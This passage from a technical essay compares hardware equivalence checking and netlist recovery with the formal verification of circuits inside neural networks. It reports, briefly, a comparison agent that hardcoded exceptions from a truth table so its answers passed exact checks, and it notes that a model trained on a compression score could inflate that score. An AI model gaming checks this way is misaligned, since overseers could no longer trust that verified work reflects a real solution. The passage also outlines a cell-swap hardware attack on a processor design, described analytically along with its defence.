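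Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library scored exactly 1, as did one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. Most of the near-identical pairs were logical opposites, such as XOR and XNOR, or an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. A sharper image of the same layer would not distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places, but more expensive techniques that reveal the silicon's doping might.

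The new method found all the original changes, including the three missed before, but produced more false alarms at 65 nanometres. Those changes were random, however, and an attacker could choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues showed this on the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat all software as fully privileged. They did not manufacture either version. Designers can defend against this by avoiding the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, which increased the 28-nanometre design's area by only 0.013%.

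For a reverse engineer, who has no design file to compare against, confusing two similar-looking cells is worse than misreading a wire. If the software mistakes an inverter for a buffer, the netlist has the right number of gates and the right connections, but that gate's output is wrong for every input.

### Joining two designs in a miter

Suppose the netlist is correct and an engineer wants to check whether a piece of RTL matches it. For circuits without memory, the standard method is to build a miter, a circuit that feeds the same inputs to both designs and compares their outputs with XOR gates. If the designs have several outputs, an OR gate combines the comparisons. The miter therefore outputs 1 exactly when the designs disagree. The engineer then uses a logic solver to search for an input that makes the miter output 1. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that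 none exists, the designs are equivalent.

The table compares the four-NAND circuit with the RTL expression `a ^ b`, in which `^` means XOR. The last column repeats the comparison for the netlist with the misread wire.

| a | b | n1 | n2 | n3 | y | a ^ b | Miter | Miter, misread netlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
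| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The miter never outputs 1 for the correct netlist, but it outputs 1 for the misread netlist whenever `b` is 1. The solver might therefore return `a = 0`, `b = 1` as a counterexample.

The table is easy to fill in by hand for two inputs, but for 64 inputs it has 2^64 rows, too many to list. Graz University of Technology's *Lecture Notes for Logic and Computability* (2023) describes how a solver avoids listing them. The solver gives every internal wire its own variable and turns each gate into a few short conditions. For n1 = NAND(a, b), the conditions are "n1 or a", "n1 or b", and "not n1, or not a, or not b". The number of conditions grows only in proportion to the number of gates.

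The solver then looks for a contradiction in each possible disagreement. The first is that y is 0 although a and b differ. The last gate outputs 0 only if n2 and n3 are both 1. But if a is 1 and b is 0, then n1 is 1, which makes n2 equal to 0. If a is 0 and b is 1, n3 is 0 for the same reason. The other possible disagreement is that y is 1 although a and b are equal. If both are 0, then n2 and n3 are both 1. If both are 1, then n1 is 0, which again makes n2 and n3 both 1. Either way y is 0, so the designs can never disagree. In a large circuit, one deduction of this kind can eliminate billions of rows at once.

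The University of Cambridge's *Boolean Equivalence Checker* notes that engineers normally need agreement on only some input combinations, because others never arise in use. They can add this restriction to the solver's conditions, which makes it part of the declared domain.

### Logic cones and designs with memory

Most chips also contain flip-flops, each of which stores one bit and takes a new value at every tick of the chip's clock. Engineers simplify such a design by cutting it into logic cones. A flip-flop's cone contains all the gates that determine its next value, traced back to the chip's inputs or the outputs of flip-flops. A cone contains no memory, so a miter can compare two cones.

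If two designs store the same bits and start in the same state, comparing their cones is enough to show that they are equivalent. If every next value and every output matches, the designs will stay in the same state and give the same outputs as long as they receive the same inputs. *ECE 587*, a course at the Illinois Institute of Technology, treats this as a special case in which comparing circuits with memory reduces to comparing circuits without it.

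However, the cone check can fail for designs that do match. For example, a controller might cycle through three phases, with one flip-flop for each. Exactly one of the flip-flops p0, p1 and p2 is 1 at any time. The netlist starts a motor when p2 is 1 and p0 is 0, and the recovered RTL starts it when p2 is 1. A miter for this cone treats the three stored bits as free inputs, so the solver reports a difference when p0 and p2 are both 1, a state the controller never enters.

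Sequential equivalence checking removes these false alarms. The tool in effect runs both designs side by side and checks only the states they can reach from a reset. There are usually too many to list, so the tool searches for an invariant, as Pnueli's validator did for loops. Here the invariant is that exactly one of the three bits is 1. It holds after a reset, every tick preserves it, and it rules out the false counterexample. The method also works when the recovered design stores its state differently, for example as a two-bit phase number.

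Interpretability researchers face the same question when patching puts a network into a state that may be unreachable from any prompt. A hardware engineer can settle it by proving which states are reachable, but researchers studying a language model usually have only a sample of the states that occur.

### LOCA: language models propose, a checker decides

LOCA (short for Logic Cone Attack), the system that Efe and colleagues published in November 2026, combines these checks with language models. It starts from a netlist with all the names removed and has no access to the original RTL. It works in three stages:

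1. Ordinary software extracts the cones and groups flip-flops that seem to belong together, such as the bits of one number, based on their shared control signals and connections.
2. A separate language-model agent rewrites each group's cone as compact RTL. A checker proves that the rewrite matches or returns a counterexample, and the agent may try again up to twice. If it still fails, the original gates stay in place.
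3. Further agents merge the proven pieces and remove duplicated logic. Each change has to pass a sequential proof against the previous version. A script picks the proven version with the fewest operators, and a final proof compares it with the original netlist.

The final proof establishes full equivalence, meaning that after one reset cycle, the RTL and the netlist give identical outputs in every later cycle, whatever the inputs. On the designs tested, the two final proofs in each run together took a median of 2 seconds and at most 251 seconds.

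Efe and colleagues compared LOCA with giving a model the whole netlist in one prompt. They counted a recovery as successful if it was proven equivalent to the netlist and was much more compact.

| | LOCA | Whole netlist at once |
|---|---|---|
| Model–design pairs with at least one success | 17 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Successful attempts on those pairs | 88 of 119 runs | 7 of 152 replies |
| Successful attempts on five fresh designs | 47 of 55 runs | 90 of 150 replies |

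The second row overstates LOCA's advantage because a run involves many agents and repeated feedback, whereas a reply is a single answer. In a fairer comparison, one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, worked on whole netlists with the same checker and a budget equal to the median cost of a LOCA run. It succeeded in 3 of 21 sessions, against 62 of 70 LOCA runs with the same model on the same seven designs. Efe and colleagues had also used most of the designs behind the first two rows to develop LOCA's prompts. On the five designs they had held back, LOCA's lead was much smaller, at 85% against 60%.

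Where LOCA cuts the netlist seems to matter more than the size of the pieces. Efe and colleagues tried two standard methods of dividing a graph, with a proof for every piece, in 12 runs on two designs. All 12 results were proven equivalent, but none removed more than 30% of the netlist's Boolean operators. The agents apparently needed a complete function to rewrite, which an arbitrary fragment doesn't contain. Someone dividing a neural network into parts could have the same problem, and would have no flip-flops to suggest where to cut.

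To guard against faults in their checker, Efe and colleagues rechecked 152 successful LOCA recoveries (unrelated to the 152 replies in the table) with other proof methods. The rechecks confirmed 147 and found none wrong, while the other five ran out of time. This makes the trusted base less worrying, but the rechecks weren't entirely independent, because one of the tools they used is built on Yosys, which LOCA's own tools also use to read designs.

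Scale remains a limit. The final version of LOCA recovered netlists of up to 4,909 gates, and an earlier version recovered one with 20,794. Even the smallest of Puschner's chips had 453,850 cells.

### Arithmetic and the meaning of a timeout

Multiplication is especially hard for solvers that reason one bit at a time. RTLREX, the system by Tang and colleagues, also from November 2026, handles it with algebra. It treats each bit as the number 0 or 1 and writes each gate as a polynomial. NAND(a, b) becomes 1 − ab. Since a bit squared equals itself, the four-NAND circuit simplifies as follows:

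n1 = 1 − ab

n2 = 1 − a·n1 = 1 − a + ab

n3 = 1 − b·n1 = 1 − b + ab

y = 1 − n2·n3 = a + b − 2ab

This is the polynomial for XOR. If the circuit also has an inverter on n1, it produces a carry bit c = ab. Then y + 2c = a + b, which proves without a table of cases that the gates add two one-bit numbers. For larger circuits, RTLREX subtracts the polynomial of the recovered RTL from that of the netlist and checks that the difference is zero, allowing for the fixed width of the output.

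The polynomials can become very large, so RTLREX also splits proofs into parts. One benchmark had 91,584 gates and 830 input bits, and its recovered RTL was a sum of 13 products. To prove that the netlist matched this RTL, RTLREX built an intermediate circuit with most of the netlist's structure but a simpler final addition. A solver proved that the netlist matched the intermediate circuit, and an algebraic proof showed that the intermediate circuit matched the RTL.

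RTLREX recovered all 30 netlists in a contest set, while two earlier systems recovered 26 and 23. These circuits had no memory, so the task was different from LOCA's. Tang and colleagues criticise WolFEx, the system that recovered 26, because it can report a match when its checker has found no counterexample by the time limit. RTLREX counts such a case as unknown.

This distinction affected 12 of the 30 results. RTLREX's common procedure, with fixed limits on time and size, proved only 18. Tang and colleagues proved the other 12 with higher limits or proofs tailored to the circuit, so those recoveries were right even though the common procedure had not proved them.

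### A gate-by-gate copy also passes

The main lesson from LOCA is that equivalence is not enough, since a gate-by-gate copy passes every proof. Efe and colleagues use a compression score to measure how far an answer improves on such a copy:

R = 1 − N(answer) / N(netlist).

N is the number of Boolean operators (AND, OR, XOR and NOT) in the text. A result counts as a success, or "lift", if it is proven equivalent and R is above 60%. Efe and colleagues fixed this threshold before the main runs, and LOCA stayed ahead at every threshold from 30% to 80%.

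The XOR circuit again provides an example. Each NAND consists of an AND and a NOT, so the netlist has eight operators. All the answers below are equivalent to it:

| Answer | Boolean operators | R |
|---|---|---|
| Gate-by-gate copy | 8 | 0% |
| (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a) | 5 | 37.5% |
| a XOR b | 1 | 87.5% |
| A table listing the output for each of the four inputs | 0 | 100% |
| Gate-by-gate copy with each NAND written as 1 − p·q | 0 | 100% |

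The last two answers get a perfect score without explaining anything, because R does not count table entries or arithmetic. R also depends on how wastefully the netlist is built, so the answer "a XOR b" would score 0% against a netlist with a single XOR gate.

To guard against inflated scores, Efe and colleagues never showed the models R or the threshold. When they counted all operators, including arithmetic and comparisons, LOCA still succeeded on 17 pairs, against 8 for whole-netlist prompting. Table entries and similar constructs in LOCA's proven answers amounted to at most 9% of the netlist's gates. These checks make it unlikely that LOCA's scores were inflated, but a model trained to maximise R might well find ways to inflate it.

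They also tested whether a higher R makes a design easier to understand. Haiku, a language model, answered 19 questions about one circuit's behaviour using 42 proven versions of it. Its accuracy was 44% for versions with R below 20% and between 82% and 87% for those with R of 40% or more. It scored 79% with the original designer's RTL. These results may not apply to other circuits or to human engineers.

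Tang and colleagues also use a cost score, but they review the RTL itself as well. They do not count copies of the netlist, lookup tables or long bit-by-bit formulas as high-level recoveries, even when they are exact. On a separate set of 100 circuits given as complete truth tables, RTLREX produced 100 exact answers, of which 80 passed this review. A comparison agent without RTLREX's specialised tools produced three answers that computed the right general formula and then overrode the result for a few listed inputs. Because these answers were exact on every input, an equivalence check cannot detect that the exceptions came from the truth table and not from any rule. A mechanism claim could have the same fault if it included a special case for every prompt that did not fit.

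### What takes the netlist's place in a neural network?

All these proofs are about the netlist, so a proof can be valid even if the netlist doesn't match the chip. If LOCA received the XOR circuit with the misread wire, it could recover `y = a`, prove it equivalent to the netlist and score R = 100%, even though the chip computes something else.

Efe and colleagues gave false labels to the types of gate in a small netlist, so that an AND might appear as an OR. After random simulation, even an attacker who knew how the defender had processed the netlist was left with 379 possible readings of the labels. Under each reading, a checker could prove RTL equivalent to the circuit. Of the nine readings tested, the true one gave the most compact RTL, but only by a small margin, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also produced compact RTL from false readings. Neither a proof of equivalence nor compact RTL can therefore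 confirm that the engineer identified the gates correctly.

An interpretability researcher avoids this problem because the network's parameters and the code that combines them are known exactly, so a proof could be about the network itself. The researcher would still have to specify the arithmetic, because rounding and the order of additions can differ between processors and slightly change the outputs.

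That advantage disappears if the researcher simplifies the network first, for instance by deleting small connections or replacing a layer with a more readable approximation. A proof about the simplified network may not hold for the original, just as a proof about a misread netlist may not hold for the chip. To apply the proof to the original, the researcher must separately show that the two networks match.

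The meaning of a neural network's parts also remains uncertain. A correctly identified gate has a known function, but knowing every parameter of a network doesn't establish which pattern of activity, if any, stands for "carry the one". The researcher has to propose that reading and support it with separate evidence, as with the gate labels.

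## What does an equivalence check over a bounded domain establish?

LOCA's final proofs cover every input and every clock cycle. Engineers often cannot obtain such a proof, because a design has too many possible states or a program's loops may run too long. They instead prove agreement up to a stated limit, leaving behavior beyond it unproven. Interpretability researchers published similar bounded proofs in 2026 about small image classifiers and one heavily modified language model.

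### Searching the first k steps

*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes a method from 1999 that looks for errors within a fixed number of steps. The engineer chooses a limit k, and a solver searches for a run of at most k steps that violates a stated property. If there is none, the engineer raises k and tries again. The search ends when the solver finds an error, when the problem becomes too hard, or when k reaches a value beyond which longer runs cannot reveal new errors. In 2003 the method typically outperformed its main rival only up to 60 or 80 clock cycles. Most of the relevant companies had still adopted it by then because it found errors in designs that the rival could not handle.

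Let I(s) mean that a run can start in state s, T(s, s′) that state s′ can follow s, and p(s) that the property holds in s. The solver looks for states s₀ to sₖ that satisfy

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬p(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(sₖ)).

To compare two designs, the engineer runs them side by side, as in a miter, and takes p to be "the outputs are equal". Suppose a device counts pulses with a 16-bit counter, and an analyst recovers a description that uses only 8 bits:

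```
original (a has 16 bits):     recovered (b has 8 bits):

a = 0                         b = 0
repeat:                       repeat:
    a = a + 1                     b = b + 1
    output a                      output b
```

With k = 16, the solver proves that the outputs agree for the first 16 steps. They also agree through step 255. At step 256 the original outputs 256, but the 8-bit counter wraps around and outputs 0.

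The bounded proof becomes more valuable than a test when the device takes inputs. If each step could add any integer from 0 to 3, the same check would cover all 4¹⁶ input sequences (about 4.3 billion) in one query, though still only for 16 steps.

### What Alive2's loop bound hides

Alive2, the checker for LLVM's optimisations, copies each loop body a fixed number of times and assumes that no run needs more passes (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021, *Alive2*). A verdict of "correct" therefore applies only to runs that finish within the bound. If every run exceeded the bound, any optimisation would pass, so Alive2 first checks that its assumptions leave at least one run to compare.

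The number of loop copies needed depends on the optimisation. Even optimisations that don't change loops need at least two. Vectorisation, which processes several items at once, may merge 32 passes of the old loop into one pass of the new loop, so covering two passes of the new loop requires 64 copies of the old one.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own test suite, whose ordinary tests seldom fail. They found 121 violations, although 15 came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. They reported 47 bugs, 28 of which were fixed by publication. One optimisation deleted an addition of +0.0 at the end of a floating-point calculation. Adding +0.0 to −0.0 gives +0.0, so the shortened code could return −0.0 where the original never did.

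To see what Alive2 misses, they tested it on 36 randomly chosen, publicly reported bugs. It detected 29. One of the seven misses involved a loop that needs about 2¹⁶ passes to finish, the same problem as the counter's but in a real compiler. Another involved an infinite loop, and the other five came from a simplification in how Alive2 models memory. In this small sample, the loop bound caused Alive2 to miss few bugs. But people had already found all of these bugs by other means, and they may well have overlooked others that appear only after thousands of passes.

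With a higher bound, and so more copies, Alive2 proved fewer of LLVM's tests correct because more checks ran out of time or memory. Real programs are even harder to check. While compiling the database program SQLite, LLVM produced about 12,200 changed functions that Alive2 tried to check. Alive2 proved 2,314 correct and found 38 violations. About 2,200 checks ran out of time or memory, and more than 7,500 functions used features that Alive2 does not support.

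### Turning a bounded result into an unbounded one

For the two counters, asking whether they can be equal in some state and differ one step later is better than asking whether they differ in the first 16 steps. A solver immediately finds such a state, a = b = 255. Because this one-step check can begin in any state, it finds a difference that a check of 255 steps from the start would miss. If the recovered counter had 16 bits, no such state would exist, and since both counters start at 0, they would agree forever, by induction. *Bounded Model Checking* (Wu, 2011) lists induction among the techniques for making bounded checks complete.

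Like the cone check on the motor controller, induction can raise a false alarm about a state that never occurs. If the device and the recovered description both reset their counts to 0 on reaching 100, the 8-bit counter is adequate, but the solver still reports that the two would differ after 255. The engineer has to add the invariant that the count stays below 100.

The alternative is to find a large enough bound. In *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues define a completeness threshold as a number of steps CT such that, if there is no counterexample of length CT or less, there is none at all. For a property that should hold in every state, CT can be the number of steps in the shortest route to the farthest reachable state. The original pair of counters passes through 65,536 combined states before repeating, so a check of 65,535 steps determines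 whether they are equivalent. With the reset at 100, 99 steps are enough.

Finding the smallest threshold is no easier than solving the original problem. If the property holds, the smallest threshold is 0, so anyone who knew it would already know whether the property holds. Engineers therefore use an overestimate based on the system's graph of states, which can grow exponentially with the number of stored bits. A 64-bit counter would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, and every step adds another copy of the design to the solver's formula. However, Clarke and colleagues note that the threshold is quite small for many real systems.

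### Certifying a neural circuit over a region of inputs

Bounds on neural networks usually limit the inputs instead of the number of steps. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that a neural circuit stays close to its network throughout a continuous region. Let f_G(z) be the network's output on input z, and f_C(z) the circuit's output when every part outside it has a fixed value. For a region Z and a tolerance δ, they require

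∀z ∈ Z: |f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ.

Z consists of small boxes around chosen images. Each box contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the chosen image by more than ε. For an image of 784 pixels, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to test one by one.

The check joins the network and a copy of the circuit at a shared input, as in a miter, but allows their outputs to differ by up to δ, where a miter requires exact equality. The verification program α,β-CROWN then computes bounds on the difference. If the bounds are too loose to decide whether the condition holds, the program splits the problem into cases.

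A toy network with one input x shows what such a certificate adds to testing. The network outputs max(0, x) + 0.1 · max(0, x − 0.5), and the circuit keeps only the first term. Tests at x = 0.2 and x = 0.4 find no gap between their outputs. But the gap is 0.1 · max(0, x − 0.5), which reaches 0.05 at x = 1 and 0.15 at x = 2. With a tolerance of δ = 0.05, the circuit therefore passes over the region from 0 to 1 but fails over 0 to 2.

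Hadad and colleagues build a circuit by starting with the whole network and trying to remove its parts one at a time. In the convolutional networks, the parts are filters, each of which detects one pattern across the image. The proof-based version accepts a removal only if α,β-CROWN certifies the result over the whole region. The sampling-based version accepts a removal if the gap is small enough on the original images.

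| Task | Parts in network | ε | δ | Sampled circuit: average size | Sampled circuits within δ over the region | Proof-based circuit: average size | Time per proof-based circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
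| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proof-based circuits all stay within the tolerance, because the procedure accepts only circuits that do. They are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, which took under half a second each. The certificates are therefore practical for networks of this size.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the proofs. Each circuit covers a batch of just three images, and the sampling method tested only those three. A method that also tested slightly altered images, or searched for the worst ones, would have been a stronger baseline. Hadad and colleagues write that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break the sampled circuits, but their results for the smallest regions contradict this. With ε at 0.007 on the photographs, 73.7% of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance.

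The result also depends on which outputs are compared. On the three classification tasks, the main results compare only the score for the right class. A change of 2.0 in that score changes the odds of the class by a factor of about seven, so a circuit can be within tolerance and still pick a different class. For the digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring the winning class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. Of the sampled circuits, 73% met this criterion, but only 6% passed when every class's score had to stay within 4.0 of its original value.

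Larger regions make the circuits less useful as explanations because the circuits include more of the network. On the digits, the average proof-based circuit grew from 14.5 of 34 neurons at ε = 0.005 to 28.8 at ε = 0.05. For aircraft taxiing at ε = 0.01, the average circuit kept 7.9 of the 8 filters, so the certificate mostly compares the network with itself.

### Which values may the rest of the network take?

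The certificates above set everything outside the circuit to zero, which a network may never do on a real input. Hadad and colleagues also certify a condition they call patching robustness. They hold the circuit's input x fixed and let the outside parts take the activity they have on any input z in a region:

∀z ∈ Z: |f_C(x | outside parts as on z) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ.

This partly answers the objection that patching mixes activity from many inputs, since all the replacement values come from one z. Of the circuits found with zero or average values, 33% to 63% met the condition, depending on the task and method. These rates exclude checks that timed out, which were 31% of the total on the photographs. The certified circuits there kept 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each.

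Unfortunately, Z is again a small box around x, so the patched activity comes from an almost identical image and removes very little information. If ε were 0, z would equal x, every part outside the circuit would keep its normal activity, and a circuit with no parts would pass. In the name task, by contrast, patching from a sentence with a different answer removes the information that the circuit is supposed to supply.

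The results show signs of this. On the digits, certified circuits averaged 23.2 neurons at ε = 0.05 but only 11.3 at ε = 0.005, where the rest of the network could still supply most of the answer. In a later experiment that combined both kinds of robustness, one run did return an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded. Such a certificate shows that small disturbances elsewhere don't disrupt the circuit, but it is poor evidence that the circuit produces the behaviour.

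### Four grades of minimality

A researcher who certifies a circuit usually also wants it to contain nothing unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four versions of this requirement with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts whose values it combines with XOR, written ⊕:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. The network therefore outputs x₂. A circuit matches the network if it also outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

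| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Some part exists whose removal breaks the match | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the match | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the match | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The second example is locally minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel, so removing only one of them changes the output. Removing both leaves v₁, which still matches. The pair v₂ and v₄ contains no smaller matching circuit, but v₁ alone also matches and is smaller.

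The first five parts, which Hadad and colleagues give as their example of the weakest grade, are locally minimal, because removing any one of them changes the output. They are therefore wrong to say that the example meets no stricter grade. The whole network is a better example, because v₆ contributes nothing. The mistake shows how easily parts that cancel each other out mislead people, even in a network this small.

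Higher grades of minimality take more checks. With 34 neurons, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 6 checks, and a single pass through the neurons takes 34. Repeating the pass until no single neuron can be removed guarantees local minimality and takes up to 595 checks. In the toy network, this repeated pass removes v₆ and keeps the other five parts, because it only tests removing one part at a time.

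A single pass does guarantee subset-minimality if adding parts to a matching circuit never breaks the match. The toy network lacks this property, because v₁ alone matches but v₁ with v₂ does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined robustness condition has this property, provided that every mixture of activity from different inputs in the patching region also occurs on some single input in that region. This requirement is demanding for a layered network because the second layer's activity depends on the first's, so one image's first-layer activity will seldom occur together with another's second-layer activity. The guarantee therefore probably does not strictly cover the networks they tested.

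For the highest grade, they search for blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal from the network breaks the match. Under the same assumption, every matching circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set, which puts a lower limit on the circuit's size. In some runs on the digits, the circuit from the single pass was already at that limit. Trying every group of up to three neurons takes 6,579 checks per image, whereas the edges of GPT-2 small form more than 5 trillion groups of three.

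### A language model rebuilt for verification

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies a language model of GPT-2's size on two small tasks. The model has to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double, in the first task, and close a square or curly bracket in the second. The paper defines four properties of a neural circuit C over a declared domain D. In the definitions, d(C, x) is whichever of the two candidate tokens the circuit scores higher on prompt x, and P is a short reference program.

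| Property | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Equivalence with the program | ∀x ∈ D: d(C, x) = P(x) |
| Invariance to details that a relation R declares irrelevant | ∀x, x′ ∈ D: R(x, x′) ⇒ d(C, x) = d(C, x′) |
| Necessity of each edge e | ∀e ∃x ∈ D: d(C, x) ≠ d(C without e, x) |
| Robustness | ∀x ∈ D: changing each number in the final internal state by at most ε leaves d(C, x) the same |

A model with about 8,000 parameters passed all four on both tasks, each with 128 possible inputs. At GPT-2's size, ordinary components produce formulas too hard for a solver. Somani therefore trained a variant with piecewise linear attention and activation functions, then removed its normalisation layers, which involve division and square roots.

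Somani first looked for circuits by deleting edges, testing each choice on fresh prompts and then adding those prompts to the set used for the next choice. An earlier trial had seemed exact on 128 prompts, but these turned out to be 16 prompts repeated eight times.

| Prompts used to choose the circuit | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
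| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The last bracket circuit was exact only because it had grown to 340 edges and included all 144 of the model's attention heads. The last quote circuit had 17 edges and made one error. Both tasks need the same algorithm (find the opening mark and copy its type), so the difference must come from how this model distributes the computation across its components. A researcher who had stopped at the first bracket circuit would have reported perfect agreement on 256 prompts.

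### Retraining around an installed program

After these attempts, Somani changed the model to suit the proof, replacing the attention patterns of two heads in the quote circuit with short programs. Each program picks which earlier token to read, using only token identities and positions. The altered model then needed retraining to recover its accuracy.

After retraining, the 8,000-parameter model recovered its behaviour without using the programs. One run matched the original's output probabilities almost perfectly, but the model could still bypass the installed program. When Somani penalised the model for not depending on each replaced head, the computation moved to a different head. A stricter penalty and one more round of replacement worked.

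The same approach failed at GPT-2's size. The retrained model answered every prompt correctly, but removing both programs together didn't change its answers. Somani then found that, before any program was installed, removing the two original heads had left 1,256 of 1,280 answers correct, so the model already had a backup route for 98% of the prompts. Retraining had extended that route to the other 24. Comparing outputs could not have revealed this, because they were all correct.

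Somani froze every parameter outside the programs and trained only the parts that turn the programs' selections into output. Removing the programs therefore leaves exactly the same network as it would have before this training, so the training cannot have created a new bypass, though the old backup route remains.

The final circuit is a chain of three edges that runs from the token embeddings, which represent the tokens as numbers, to the first layer's feed-forward block, then to one program head, then to the output scores. Somani verified all four properties on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. Two of the properties, invariance and necessity, add little here. Invariance follows from equivalence whenever the reference program ignores the same details. Necessity is almost automatic in a chain, since cutting any edge disconnects the answer from the prompt. The circuit then always gives the same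 quote mark and is wrong on 640 prompts, half of the total.

A robustness bound also covers final internal states close to those tested. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final state. If m is the winner's lead and w is the sum of the absolute differences between the two candidates' weights, the decision stays the same as long as each number changes by less than m / w. For example, if the state has three numbers and the weights differ by 2, −1 and 0.5, then w is 3.5, and a lead of 0.07 allows changes smaller than 0.02. The smallest value of m / w over the 1,280 prompts was 0.015, but changing a single word in a prompt could easily shift the final state by more than that.

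This verifies a modified model, not the original. The modified model has different attention and activation functions, no normalisation, a hand-installed program and recalibrated connections. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is about 11% higher than that of an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same data. Somani states that the original heads may not implement the program. Somani's method changes the model until the description fits, which is closer to replacing part of a chip with a documented module than to DeCompCert's search for source code that fits an unchanged binary.

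### When the domain is a list of prompts

Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare its decisions with the program's. The final checks required no solver search, only exact arithmetic on each prompt. This result belongs in the first row of the earlier table of four grades, agreement on a test set, and the test set here is the whole declared domain.

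Exhaustive testing was a complete proof for the triangular-number function, which has only 256 inputs. But 1,280 prompts are a tiny fraction of the texts in which a model may have to close a quotation. They do not support the 3/n bound either, because Somani chose the program, calibrated the model and selected the circuit on those same prompts. The 512 fresh prompts that the 340-edge bracket circuit passed are better evidence of how it will do on a new prompt, although that test is not a verification.

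Somani also kept a counterexample from outside the domain, a synthetic input at most three tokens long on which the claim fails. Another experiment shows that a solver can find new counterexamples when the domain extends beyond a list of known examples. Somani proposed a program to explain a quote circuit from a different, sparser model, and the program was right on every example used to choose it. A solver then searched a larger set of abstract inputs, using a small network as a stand-in for the circuit, and found an input consisting of an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. On that input, the circuit output a single quote and the program output a double quote.

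### Stating the bound

An honest claim about one of the digit circuits would be roughly that, for three specific images of a 7 and every image that differs from one of them by at most 0.01 in each pixel value, the circuit's score for "7" is within 2.0 of the network's when all other neurons are set to zero. The phrase "provably robust circuit" omits the images, the pixel bound, the score tolerance and the zeroing of other neurons, all of which a reader needs to judge the claim. For the quote circuit, an author must also name the rebuilt model and state that the comparison covers only the two quote-mark tokens, because the model might score a comma higher than either one.

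The claim should also state which checks ran out of time and what arithmetic the proof uses. Somani's proof uses exact fractions, but the running model rounds its numbers. The candidate scores differed by at most about 0.00000001 between the two, far too little to matter here, but this figure was measured and is not part of the proof.

Researchers could also borrow Alive2's check for empty claims. Before certifying a circuit, they could test whether a circuit with no parts would pass under the same region, tolerance and replacement values. If it would, the certificate provides no information about the circuit.

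### Why network bounds are hard to lift

Induction worked on the counters because each step applies the same rule to a state of fixed size. The layers of GPT-2 have different parameters, so a proof about one layer does not carry over to the next. The number of layers is fixed, so a proof could in principle treat each one separately. Researchers would instead like to lift the limits on the size of the region and the length of the text.

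There is no obvious repeating step that would extend a proof to a larger ε or a longer text. A certificate at ε = 0.01 does not imply one at 0.011, because a neuron that was inactive throughout the smaller box may become active in the larger one. A longer text gives each attention head more positions to weigh against one another, which can change how much it reads from all the earlier ones. GPT-2 also has separate learned parameters for each position, up to the 1,024th, so a proof about texts of 20 tokens does not involve the parameters used at position 21.

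A language model runs in a loop when it writes, adding one token at a time with the same parameters. But its state is the whole text so far, and an inductive proof would need an invariant that holds for every text the model could reach. Recurrent networks, an older design, are closer to the counters because they update a fixed-size state with the same parameters at every step. A completeness threshold exists for them in principle, but a network that stores 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and the general upper limit on the threshold is almost as large.

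A proof about which token an installed program selects could cover texts of any length, because a rule such as "read the most recent opening quote" has the same meaning at position 20 and position 900. The learned parts on either side of the program would still need their own proof. Somani's verification instead computes the program's selection separately for each of the 1,280 prompts.

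## How exact must a description of a network be?

DeCompCert and LOCA can require an exact match because a short exact description, the original C program or RTL, is known to have existed. A neural network may have no such description, and training seldom reduces unimportant contributions to exactly zero. A description short enough to read therefore almost always leaves a remainder, the part of what the network does that the description doesn't account for.

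Exact matches can also be chained without introducing error, as in DeCompCert's nine stages. If each stage were only nearly right, the errors could accumulate and make the whole chain badly wrong.

Researchers have tried two substitutes for exact equality. One is to measure how often the description and the network agree, and the other is to prove that the network reaches some minimum accuracy.

### Translating a transformer into a program

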